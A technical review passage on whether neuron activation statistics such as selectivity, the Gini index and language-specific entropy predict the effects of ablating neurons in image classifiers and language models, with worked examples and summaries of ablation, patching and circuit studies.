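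On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was 0.095, and ablating many highly selective neurons had hardly any effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. On ImageNet, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Results were similar when selectivity was replaced with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class.

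They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, and suggested that highly selective neurons may even harm a network. Part of their reason was that batch normalization, which standardises each channel's values during training, made CIFAR-10 networks less selective and more robust to ablation. The case for harm is weaker, because a rank correlation doesn't show whether ablating any neuron lowered the loss, as ablating a harmful one should.

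The results also depend on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues set channels to zero because setting them to their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, and most later experiments on selectivity also used zero. Among on-off neurons with equal weights and peak activations, zero ablation gives exactly the reverse of the Gini ranking, as derived above. These experiments therefore used the method least favourable to rarely active neurons.

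### Damage to individual classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that overall accuracy does not show what selective neurons do. They ablated single channels in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One AlexNet channel responded to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

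For more than half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Ablating any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, as in the earlier example of a thousand classes. If a neuron is active on only one of 365 equally common classes, setting it to zero can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. With ten classes, the limit is 10 points. When there are many classes, removing a perfectly selective neuron can therefore have only a small effect on overall accuracy, even if the network relies on it heavily for one of them.

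The correlations in AlexNet fit this account. Ablating a more selective channel tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-affected class. The sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights, which can be computed without activations, was related to both kinds of damage.

A channel's selectivity also helped to predict which class its ablation would harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting points and fitted a classifier to the channels of three of them. Given a channel's selectivity for each class, the classifier correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38% of the channels in the other two copies, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

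The accuracy drop for the worst-affected class tends to overstate the damage, because the largest of 365 drops will partly reflect chance, and each class in Places had only 200 test images. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations so that each new direction was a random mixture of channels, then ablated those directions instead. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they ablated real channels, so chance alone can't explain the damage. Overall accuracy differed very little between the two.

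A Gini index doesn't use class labels, so it can't identify which class depends on a neuron. At best, it could help researchers choose which neurons to test class by class.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, applied the selectivity formula to the effects of ablation. They scored each neuron on how selectively it was active and on how selectively its ablation changed accuracy across classes. Their networks had three convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, and classified handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters or pictures of clothing. They compared the two scores by drawing maps that placed neurons with similar activations close together, then colouring the neurons by each score in turn.

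The coloured regions didn't match, and the neurons most selective for a class often weren't the most active on an example of it. Neither selectivity nor activity alone explained the effects of ablation. In the clothing network, almost three times as many neurons had their most selective ablation effect on trousers as on the next class, and ablating a few neurons improved accuracy on that second class. Meyes and colleagues concluded that none of activation size, selectivity or ablation effect is enough on its own to measure a neuron's importance.

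Meyes and colleagues drew that conclusion from looking at maps and gave no neuron-by-neuron correlation between the scores. The formula is also unsuited to changes in accuracy, because these can be positive or negative. If ablation changes accuracy by 2 points on one class and by an average of −1.9 on the others, the score is 3.9/0.1 = 39, whereas it never exceeds 1 for activations. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, but a few such extreme values could still dominate the maps' colours.

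### Comparing neurons within a layer

Comparing an activation statistic with ablation can mislead, even across many networks, if the comparison mixes neurons that play different roles. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, showed that analyzing neurons from different layers together can reverse the relation between an activation statistic and the effect of ablation. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), using 50 random starting points per setting for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. They ranked the neurons and set them to zero in groups, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

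When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer of the MNIST networks separately, ablating those with the highest mutual information generally did the most damage. When they ranked neurons across the whole network, ablating those with the lowest mutual information did more damage than ablating neurons at random. This happened because mutual information was generally lower in the first hidden layer than in the second, especially after training with dropout. Ablating in this order therefore removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second, and the second layer can't compute anything useful without the first.

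They identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and ablation effects of 5, 6 and 7, while three in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and effects of 1, 2 and 3. The two rankings are identical within each layer, but the Spearman correlation across all six neurons is −0.54.

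The paradox doesn't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, because they also calculated the correlations layer by layer and still found a negative relation in the early CIFAR-10 layers, though none in the later ones. One possible reason is batch normalization, which all their convolutional networks used unless they stated otherwise. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks with batch normalization, and also in networks with sigmoid activations, which squeeze every sum into the range from 0 to 1. The ablation methods also differed. Morcos and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time, which can miss redundant neurons entirely, while Amjad and colleagues ablated growing groups of neurons.

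Another of the statistics that Amjad and colleagues tested is closer to the Gini index than selectivity is. They recorded only whether each ReLU neuron was active or silent, and computed the entropy of that record:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. This entropy needs no labels. For an on-off neuron, whose Gini index is 1 − p, it peaks at a Gini index of 0.5 and falls to zero at either extreme. Among neurons active on less than half the inputs, those with the lowest entropy are therefore those with the highest Gini index.

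In the first hidden layer of the FashionMNIST networks, ablating low-entropy neurons did less damage than ablating random ones, and ablating high-entropy neurons did more. Rarely active neurons have low entropy and a high Gini index, so if a high Gini index meant importance, ablating them should have done more damage than ablating random neurons. This evidence is indirect because a low-entropy group can also include neurons that are almost always active. The effect was weaker than for mutual information.

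Even within a layer, a statistic computed for one neuron at a time can miss information that neurons carry jointly. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off neurons, each active on half of the inputs in either class. If the class is A whenever exactly one of them is active and B otherwise, the pair determines the class, though neither neuron alone gives any information about it. Each neuron has a Gini index of 0.5 whether or not their activity is coordinated in this way.

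Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that the relation can also reverse with depth. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. The network has an initial layer followed by four modules, which they number 4 to 7. Within one module at a time, they set channels to zero, either from most to least selective or in random order.

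In modules 4, 5 and 6 of the trained networks, ablating the most selective channels first did less damage than ablating channels in random order, but in module 7 it did more. Selective channels were therefore less important than average only in the early and intermediate modules. Channels near the output have to provide information about particular classes, so it makes sense that the network relies on selective ones there.

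Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell back in modules 4 to 6 over the next few. Ablating selective channels in modules 4 and 6 did more damage during those early epochs than later, but ablating random channels did more damage throughout. Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in those modules. A strong penalty from the start considerably reduced final accuracy, but the same penalty from the second epoch onward made little difference.

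Selective channels may therefore be partly left over from an early stage of training when the network needed them. That would explain why a trained network contains many of them but performs almost as well without them. Ablation at the end of training measures what the finished network uses, so it can't show what a neuron contributed earlier in training.

### Activation size and gradients

The size of an activation is an even simpler statistic than its selectivity, and it can be a very poor guide to ablation. In the 100-image test described earlier, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures with the fall in the score of the network's top label when they removed a filter. The network was Inception, another ImageNet classifier, with 5,484 filters in the layers they examined. For each image, they took the ten filters that a measure ranked highest and ablated them one by one. The correlations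 with the ablation effects were:

| Measure | Correlation with ablation effect |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |

Internal influence averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the real image, without multiplying by the change in the activation. All three measures that did better than activation use gradients, so they account for how the rest of the network responds to the filter. A ReLU activation is never negative, so its sign can't show whether the filter raises or lowers the label's score.

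The figure of 0.07 shows that the order of filters within a measure's top ten had almost no relation to their effects. Activation may still be useful for finding important filters, because the test compared only those in the top ten. A measure could separate the top ten from the other 5,474 well and still rank the ten badly. The test also used activation on only one image, whereas a Gini index describes how activations vary over many.

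In a test on 100 images, removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after an average of 3.7 filters, and only three images needed more than ten. But removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for just five images.

### Average percentage of zeros

Researchers who delete neurons to make networks smaller have treated sparse activity as a sign that a neuron is unimportant. In 2016, Hu and colleagues proposed scoring each ReLU neuron by its average percentage of zeros, the share of its activations that are zero over a dataset, and deleting the neurons with the highest scores. As shown earlier, a neuron's Gini index is at least as high as this share, and equals it for an on-off neuron. Using the Gini index as importance would therefore mean keeping the neurons that this method deletes first. In the table of cats and dogs, neuron 3 is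 zero on 87.5% of the images, neuron 2 on 50%, and neurons 1 and 4 on none. The method would delete neuron 3 first, although it has the highest Gini index.

The pruning method is right about some neurons in the networks that Amjad and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The third hidden layer had 250 neurons, but only about 70 appeared to be active. Ablating those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while ablating all the others had a negligible effect. A Gini ranking can be badly wrong in such a layer, because a neuron that fires on only one image out of 10,000 has the maximum index and would rank above all the neurons that the network needs to classify images.

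Deleting the bed channel in AlexNet would be the opposite mistake. Ablating it hardly affected overall accuracy, so a pruning method might well remove it, but the smaller network would then be much worse at recognising youth hostels.

Successful pruning is also weaker evidence than ablation if the researchers retrain the network afterwards, because the remaining neurons may learn to compensate for the deleted ones. Amjad and colleagues note that an earlier method, which pruned neurons by the entropy of their outputs or by their weights, performed satisfactorily only after retraining.

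*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring accuracy immediately after removal. Its score is computed from recorded activations, but it depends on the relations between neurons in a layer, which a per-neuron Gini does not measure. The test grouped the units in the main hidden layers of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, by whether their scores were low, middle or high within their layer. Removing high-scoring units reduced accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. Activation statistics can therefore predict ablation effects in at least some networks, though this result comes from a small model on an easy task.

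### Neurons in language models

Some rarely active neurons in language models may matter more than average. The universal neurons described earlier, which tend to be less active than others but have larger weights, are a possible example. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), ablated universal and non-universal neurons at several points in training. At every point, ablating the universal neurons raised the loss substantially more, while ablating the others often had a negligible effect. But the study didn't select neurons for sparsity, so the damage may be due more to their large weights than to how rarely they are active.

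Activation size can also identify an important group of neurons when the inputs all come from one task. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses such groups to choose training text that resembles a target task. In this method, a neuron is one column of a weight matrix, and its "impact" is the change in that matrix's output after the removal of the column:

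impact = |h · wₖ|

Here h is the input to the layer and wₖ is the column. Removing the column changes only one entry of the output, from h · wₖ to zero. The impact is therefore the absolute size of the neuron's own output before any later layer has used it, although it resembles an ablation effect.

The method selects the neurons with the largest impact in each layer for each input. Deactivating the selected neurons, 0.12% of the total, reduced performance by 23.5%. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.07 that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for activations, because selecting the largest outputs can find a group that matters collectively even if a neuron's rank within the group barely predicts its individual effect.

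#### Language activation probability entropy

The closest relative of the Gini index in research on language models measures how a neuron's activity is divided among languages. Tang and colleagues introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, in 2024. For each language k, they take the share of tokens rₖ on which the neuron's activation is positive, and divide it by the sum of these shares over all the languages to get qₖ. The score is

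LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

A low score means the neuron is active mostly in one or a few languages. With seven languages, the score runs from 0 for a neuron active in only one of them to ln 7 (about 1.95) for a neuron equally active in all. Like the Gini index, it measures concentration regardless of scale. A neuron active on every French token and one active on one French token in 10,000 both score 0 if neither is active in any other language.

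Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this weakness with a revised score that subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest activation rate in any language. Of two neurons with equal entropy, the revised score favours the more active one.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticises both scores for recording only whether each activation is positive. They would miss a neuron whose activation is positive on nearly all tokens but much higher in French, or one with distinctive negative values in English. The paper's method instead compares the full distributions of activations in each pair of languages, and selects neurons whose activations in one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those in the rest.

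The test, which covered seven languages, replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages over the other languages and measured how much the loss rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the neurons that LAPE or its revision had assigned to English caused no measurable damage to English. Ablating the English neurons found by the new method raised the loss on English by 1.47 on Wikipedia text and by 1.87 on a second text set. On Wikipedia, the damage per neuron to the intended language, averaged over the seven languages, was 4.9 times as high for the new method as for LAPE.

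Comparing damage per neuron isn't entirely fair, because LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method 2,972, and the effects of ablating neurons together don't just add up. A second comparison used equal numbers of neurons and divided the damage to the intended languages by the damage to the others. This ratio was 4 to 8 times as high for the new method as for LAPE in Llama-3.1-8B, and at least 18 times as high in the smaller SmolLM3-3B.

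Ablating the neurons that the new method assigned to Chinese alone raised the Chinese loss on Wikipedia by only 0.01, compared with 0.33 for LAPE. But ablating 232 neurons that it assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A score designed to find neurons specific to one language can miss those that two languages share, even when ablating them raises the loss in both.

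These results show that how well activation statistics predict ablation effects depends on which statistic is used. They don't show that such statistics are poor predictors in general, since the new method also uses only activations. The comparison comes from a study that proposes one of the competing methods, so an independent test would be useful.

#### Features from sparse autoencoders

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason why recorded activations can fail to predict the effects of ablation. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which represent a language model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an activation value on every token, and researchers can ablate it much like a neuron.

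In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though ablating the top-ranked feature changed the model's activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

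They prove that even a complete record of activations and outputs on natural inputs generally doesn't determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose two networks each contain two neurons whose activations, a₁ and a₂, are equal on every input. The first network outputs a₁ and the second outputs a₂. Both networks have the same activations and outputs on every input, so any statistic computed from them is the same too. Yet setting a₁ to zero removes the first network's whole output and has no effect on the second's. Ablation makes the two activations differ, which never happens in the record.

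Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than recorded activations did. They tested features in versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on eleven tasks. When ablating a single feature changed the output, a gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe fitted to the activations. The probe may have scored below 50% because it used only the final token's activations, and so predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

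Multiplying a feature's average activation by the output's average sensitivity to it can underestimate the effect of ablating a rarely active feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of its activation on that prompt but doesn't respond to it on the others. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, so their product predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.1 on average. The true average is 1, because the feature is active exactly when the output is sensitive to it. The same error can occur for a neuron with a high Gini index, since most of its total activation comes from a few inputs. Its ablation effect depends on how the network responds to it on those inputs, and its activations don't measure that response.

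## How concentrated is a network's computation by each measure?

The layer Gini measures how unequal the neurons' activity is, so a high value doesn't show that the few most active neurons account for most of the layer's effect on the output. We can measure how unequally the neurons affect the output by ablating each one in turn and computing the Gini index of the resulting effects, called the effect Gini. The table shows both measures for the four neurons A to D from earlier.

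| | A | B | C | D | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.456 |
| Zero-ablation effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.470 |
| Mean-ablation effect | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.667 |

The maximum Gini index for four neurons is 0.75. By this index, activity and zero-ablation effects are almost equally concentrated, but on different neurons. Neuron A accounts for 59% of total activity, and neuron D for 61% of the total zero-ablation effect. The index doesn't depend on the neurons' order, so similar values don't show that both measures rank the same neurons highest.

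The two indices can also differ widely. In the table of cats and dogs, the layer Gini across average activations is 0. But under zero ablation, the network that adds neurons 1 and 4 depends equally on those two and not at all on neurons 2 and 3, so its effect Gini is 0.5. Under mean ablation, only neuron 4 has an effect, so the effect Gini is 0.75.

### Rescaled and silent neurons

The layer Gini depends on the scale of each neuron's activations, which can change without affecting what the network computes. If we multiply neuron A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, a ReLU network's function and ablation effects stay the same. But A's average activation rises from 1 to 10, and the layer Gini rises from 0.456 to 0.703.

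Rescaling can also lower the layer Gini to 0. If we double B's activations, multiply C's and D's by 10, and divide their outgoing weights by the same factors, all four averages equal 1. The same function can therefore have a layer Gini anywhere from 0 to just below the maximum. SwiGLU layers allow the same rescaling, because each activation is the product of two numbers, one of which is proportional to the weights that produce it.

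Training often narrows this freedom. A penalty on squared weights favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, because this balance minimises the penalty when the product of the two lengths is fixed. The layer Gini of a trained network is then not arbitrary, but it partly reflects the training method.

Silent neurons raise the index too, just as silent inputs raise the index of a single neuron. If we add m neurons that are never active to a layer of N neurons, the earlier formula for silent inputs becomes

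new index = (NG + m) / (N + m)

Adding four silent neurons to neurons A to D raises the layer Gini from 0.456 to 0.728, although the silent neurons contribute nothing to the computation. In the CIFAR-10 layer mentioned earlier, where only about 70 of 250 neurons appeared to be active, the layer Gini would be 0.72 even if those 70 all had the same average activation.

The effect Gini has the same weakness, because ablating a silent neuron changes nothing and adds a zero to the list of effects. The four extra neurons raise it from 0.470 to 0.735 for zero ablation and from 0.667 to 0.833 for mean ablation. A wide layer with many unused neurons will therefore look more concentrated than a narrow one, whichever index we use.

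### Sparsity and performance

Despite these problems, the layer Gini and similar measures can show how activity changes within a single model with fixed weights. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* compares a language model's last hidden state, the vector it uses to predict the next token, on easier and harder inputs. The paper defines the Gini index as one of its measures, but its main results use others, such as the share of total squared activation in the largest 10% of entries.

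That share was higher for harder maths problems, for multiple-choice questions with more wrong options, for longer contexts and for prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy was lower where the share was higher (correlation −0.915).

The trend is much weaker for individual inputs. The MATH-500 correlations are probably large because they use averages over the problems at each difficulty level. On DeepMath-103K, a larger set of maths problems, the correlation between difficulty and the top-10% share was only 0.13 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 1.5 billion. In the smaller model's eighth layer, it was −0.09.

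The researchers also trained a transformer with 1.34 billion parameters on artificial facts and tracked the share held by the largest 5% of entries. This share rose from about 0.275 to about 0.318 after 1,300 steps, then fell to about 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy remained around 75%. They suggest that a model first concentrates its activity on a few useful features and later spreads it out for inputs that it has learned well. If so, a concentrated hidden state can indicate unfamiliar input. These measurements don't show how much the largest entries affect the answer, because the researchers didn't ablate them.

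In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward, or return, the Gini index had the opposite relation with performance. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* tests a layer that divides features into groups and makes the values in each group positive, with a sum of 1. A group of four has a Gini index of 0 if each value is 0.25, and close to 0.75 if one value is almost 1. As agents with this layer learned two simulated humanoid tasks, the layer's Gini index rose along with their returns.

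This relation doesn't show that sparsity helped. The layer encourages sparsity by design because it makes the values in a group compete, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated over time. The researchers also tested a method that produces codes with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the most concentrated pattern possible. Agents that used it earned lower returns. The researchers attribute this to the method's biased gradient estimates, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from sparsity, but greater concentration alone wasn't enough to improve returns.

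Higher concentration was associated with worse answers in the language models and better returns in the agents. Neither result shows whether the most active units are the ones that performance depends on.

### Negative and very small effects

The effect Gini addresses that question more directly, and rescaling doesn't change it. But ablation effects are harder to summarise than average activations, partly because they can be negative. If ablating four neurons changes the loss by 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5, the formula gives a meaningless index of 8.75, a problem that also arises with negative activations.

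The Gini coefficient of the ablation effects is 0.18 with absolute values and 0.56 with negative effects set to zero. The first measures how unevenly the neurons influence the loss in either direction, and the second how unevenly they reduce it. Both are legitimate, so an effect Gini is ambiguous unless readers know how negative effects were treated.

Very small effects can change the Gini index even more in a large layer. Suppose that ablating any one of ten neurons in a layer of 10,000 raises the loss by 1, while ablating any one of the other 9,990 changes it by 0.01, upwards for half of them and downwards for the rest. If the effects are additive, the small ones cancel, and the ten neurons account for the entire net effect. But the absolute values of the small effects total 99.9, compared with 10 for the large ones, so the effect Gini is only 0.09. Setting the negative effects to zero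 raises it to 0.58. If the small effects are measurement noise and their true values are zero, the correct index is 0.999.

The effect Gini also depends on whether we measure damage by the increase in loss or in perplexity. If ablating three neurons raises the loss by 1, 2 and 10, the effect Gini is 0.46. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it exaggerates the largest effect. Calculated from the increases in perplexity, the effect Gini is 0.666, close to the maximum of 0.667 for three neurons.

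### Redundant neurons and joint effects

We calculate the effect Gini from ablations of one neuron at a time, so it can't show how neurons work together. The next table compares the min(1, a₁ + a₂) network from earlier with two others. As before, both neurons have an activation of 1 on the same 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The effect is the fall in the average output when we set activations to zero.

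| Output | Either neuron ablated | Sum of the two effects | Both ablated | Effect Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | undefined |
| a₁ × a₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The effects of ablating each neuron alone add up to the effect of ablating both together only in the first network. In the second, the sum leaves out the neurons' whole contribution. In the third, the output needs both neurons, so the sum counts the same contribution twice. The sum also counts a contribution twice when one neuron affects the output only through another in a later layer, because ablating either one breaks the path to the output.

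Redundancy can also produce a high effect Gini by making a minor neuron appear to be the only important one. Suppose we add a third neuron to the second network that contributes 0.01 to the average output. Ablating each neuron alone now has effects of 0, 0 and 0.01, so the effect Gini is 2/3, the maximum for three neurons. The only neuron that appears important contributes a tenth as much as the redundant pair. Self-repair can cause similar errors in language models, because later parts of the network compensate for some ablations more than others.

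### Patching effects in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, computed the Gini index of causal effects across subspaces in GPT-2 Small. Each subspace is a group of directions in the running total that the model passes from layer to layer. Huang and Hahn wanted to know whether a piece of information, such as the identity of the previous token, occupies one subspace or is spread over many.

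The method rotates the running total and divides the rotated coordinates into groups. It trains the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every group. If a group holds a single variable, such as the previous token, inputs with the same value of that variable should lie close together in that group. A group that mixes parts of several variables has many more possible combinations of values, so close neighbours are rarer.

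Huang and Hahn tested the groups using pairs of inputs that differ in one piece of information. In a procedure called patching, they replaced the activations in one subspace with those from the other input, as in counterfactual ablation, and recorded the change in the output. They then computed the Gini index of these effects across subspaces.

Four of the five tests used the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and covered the previous token, the subject's name and (in two different layers) the subject's position. The fifth used sentences about periods of time and changed the last two digits of the starting year. For each test, Huang and Hahn computed the index for the raw effects, for the effects divided by the subspace's number of dimensions, and for the effects divided by the subspace's variance. The table gives the average of all fifteen values and the average of the five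 for raw effects.

| How the running total was divided | All versions | Raw effects |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Directions of greatest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Directions of greatest variance in the largest subspaces | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Trained rotation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

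Huang and Hahn looked at examples of effect distributions and decided that an index above 0.6 shows satisfactory concentration. The trained rotation averages above this threshold, although individual values range from 0.38 to 0.90. It leads the clustered features on the adjusted effects, but the two are almost equal on the raw effects. The figures come from the best settings, which the researchers identified using these same tests, so 0.71 may be somewhat too high.

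Every row of the table describes the same model and the same information. The researchers changed only the directions along which they divided the running total, and the average index rose from 0.21 to 0.71. A low effect Gini across neurons may therefore mean that the computation is spread out, or that it is concentrated in directions that combine many neurons.

Concentration also depends on which information varies across the inputs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and Hahn used prompts that claim Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask the model to complete the same statement. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Patching one 256-dimensional subspace removed the model's use of recalled knowledge without affecting its ability to copy, while another 64-dimensional subspace was used only for copying. Each kind of information may therefore be concentrated even if the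 effects averaged over many tasks are not.

### Counting the neurons that a task needs

We can also measure concentration by counting how many neurons are enough to reproduce a given share of the network's behaviour. Suppose neurons A to D vary independently, and we mean-ablate all but the ones we keep. Keeping only D preserves 87% of the variation in the output. Keeping D and B preserves 97%, and keeping C as well preserves all of it, because A contributes only a constant. Adding silent neurons to the network raises the effect Gini but doesn't change these counts.

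*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted neurons this way in Llama 3.1 8B, using four tasks in which the model must choose the verb form that agrees with a noun. In the simplest task, the input is "The parents" and the model should favor "are" over "is". In the others, the sentence contains a second noun that could lead to the wrong verb form, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

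They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce the behaviour without the others. For each task, they scored the neurons by relevance patching on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those with the highest scores and mean-ablated the rest. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Their metric m was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one, and they calculated two ratios:

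faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the value when all the neurons are ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the neurons outside it cannot perform the task on their own.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought both ratios close to their ideal values. The model has 458,752 feedforward neurons. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates.

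If k of N candidates have equal effects and the others have none, the effect Gini is 1 − k/N. For 2.3 million candidates, it is 0.99996 when k is 100 and 0.99991 when k is 200. The second circuit is twice as large as the first, which is much easier to see from k than from the nearly identical Gini values.

Completeness also helps detect redundancy. In the min(1, a₁ + a₂) network, a₁ alone is a perfectly faithful circuit under zero ablation, but ablating a₁ leaves the output unchanged, so the completeness is 1 instead of 0. The low completeness in Llama suggests that the rest of the network had little backup capacity for choosing the right verb without the circuit.

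The 200 neurons were tested only on choosing between two forms of a verb, not on English grammar in general. Mean ablation also leaves the other neurons' average activations in place, and those averages still carry whatever the test sentences have in common. The count leaves out the contribution of attention, because only feedforward neurons were candidates.

The count depends on the chosen units, as the effect Gini does. When Arora and colleagues used the entries of the feedforward layers' outputs instead of neurons, the circuits were about 100 times as large. The connections between neurons were less sparse than the neurons. A circuit that started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

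The count also depends on how the neurons are chosen. Circuits chosen by integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between two inputs, had to be larger than those chosen by relevance patching. Each count is an upper limit on the number of neurons needed, because a better search might find a smaller set that works equally well.

A count for one task is also a poor guide to the whole network. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks relies on 100 neurons equally, and no two tasks share a neuron. Among Llama's 458,752 neurons, the effect Gini for each task is 0.9998. If we average the effects over all the tasks, 100,000 neurons, more than a fifth of the total, have equal effects, and the effect Gini is 0.78.

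Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this prompt, 257 neurons each scored at least 0.5% of the total value of the top five logits, so their scores add up to at least 128% of that total. The sum can exceed 100% because an early neuron and a later one that passes on its signal can both receive credit for the same contribution, and because other neurons have negative scores. As with the ablation effects in the earlier table, the sum doesn't measure the neurons' combined effect.

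Some single neurons still had large effects. One neuron in the model's middle layers was most active on "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues could scale its activation to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about capitals.

### A few neurons that disable a model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys a model's ability to use language. This differs from a circuit, which is a set of neurons that can sustain a behaviour. They added random noise to an input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

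The study tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in some of them three neurons were enough. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for four of the models.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |

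The collapse was often sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron ablated, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. The second ablation raised the loss on that answer by 0.5, and the third by 11.4.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the collapse occurs only when the neurons are disrupted together. If so, neither the sum of the single effects nor the effect Gini would reveal it, because each neuron would have only a modest effect when ablated alone. But they ablated the neurons in a fixed order, and the Paris example doesn't show the effect of ablating only the third. That neuron might have caused most of the damage by itself, and single ablations would then find it easily. Earlier research they cite found that changing a single weight in the same part of a model can do severe damage. Seven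 runs, ablating each neuron, each pair and all three, would distinguish the two explanations.

Many of these critical "neurons" are outputs of the matrix that feeds a feedforward layer's result into the running total, so they are closer to the massive activations described earlier than to neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues say they ruled out that the critical neurons are merely outliers in scale. Even so, replacing their values with zero may be particularly disruptive, as it was for massive activations in some models.

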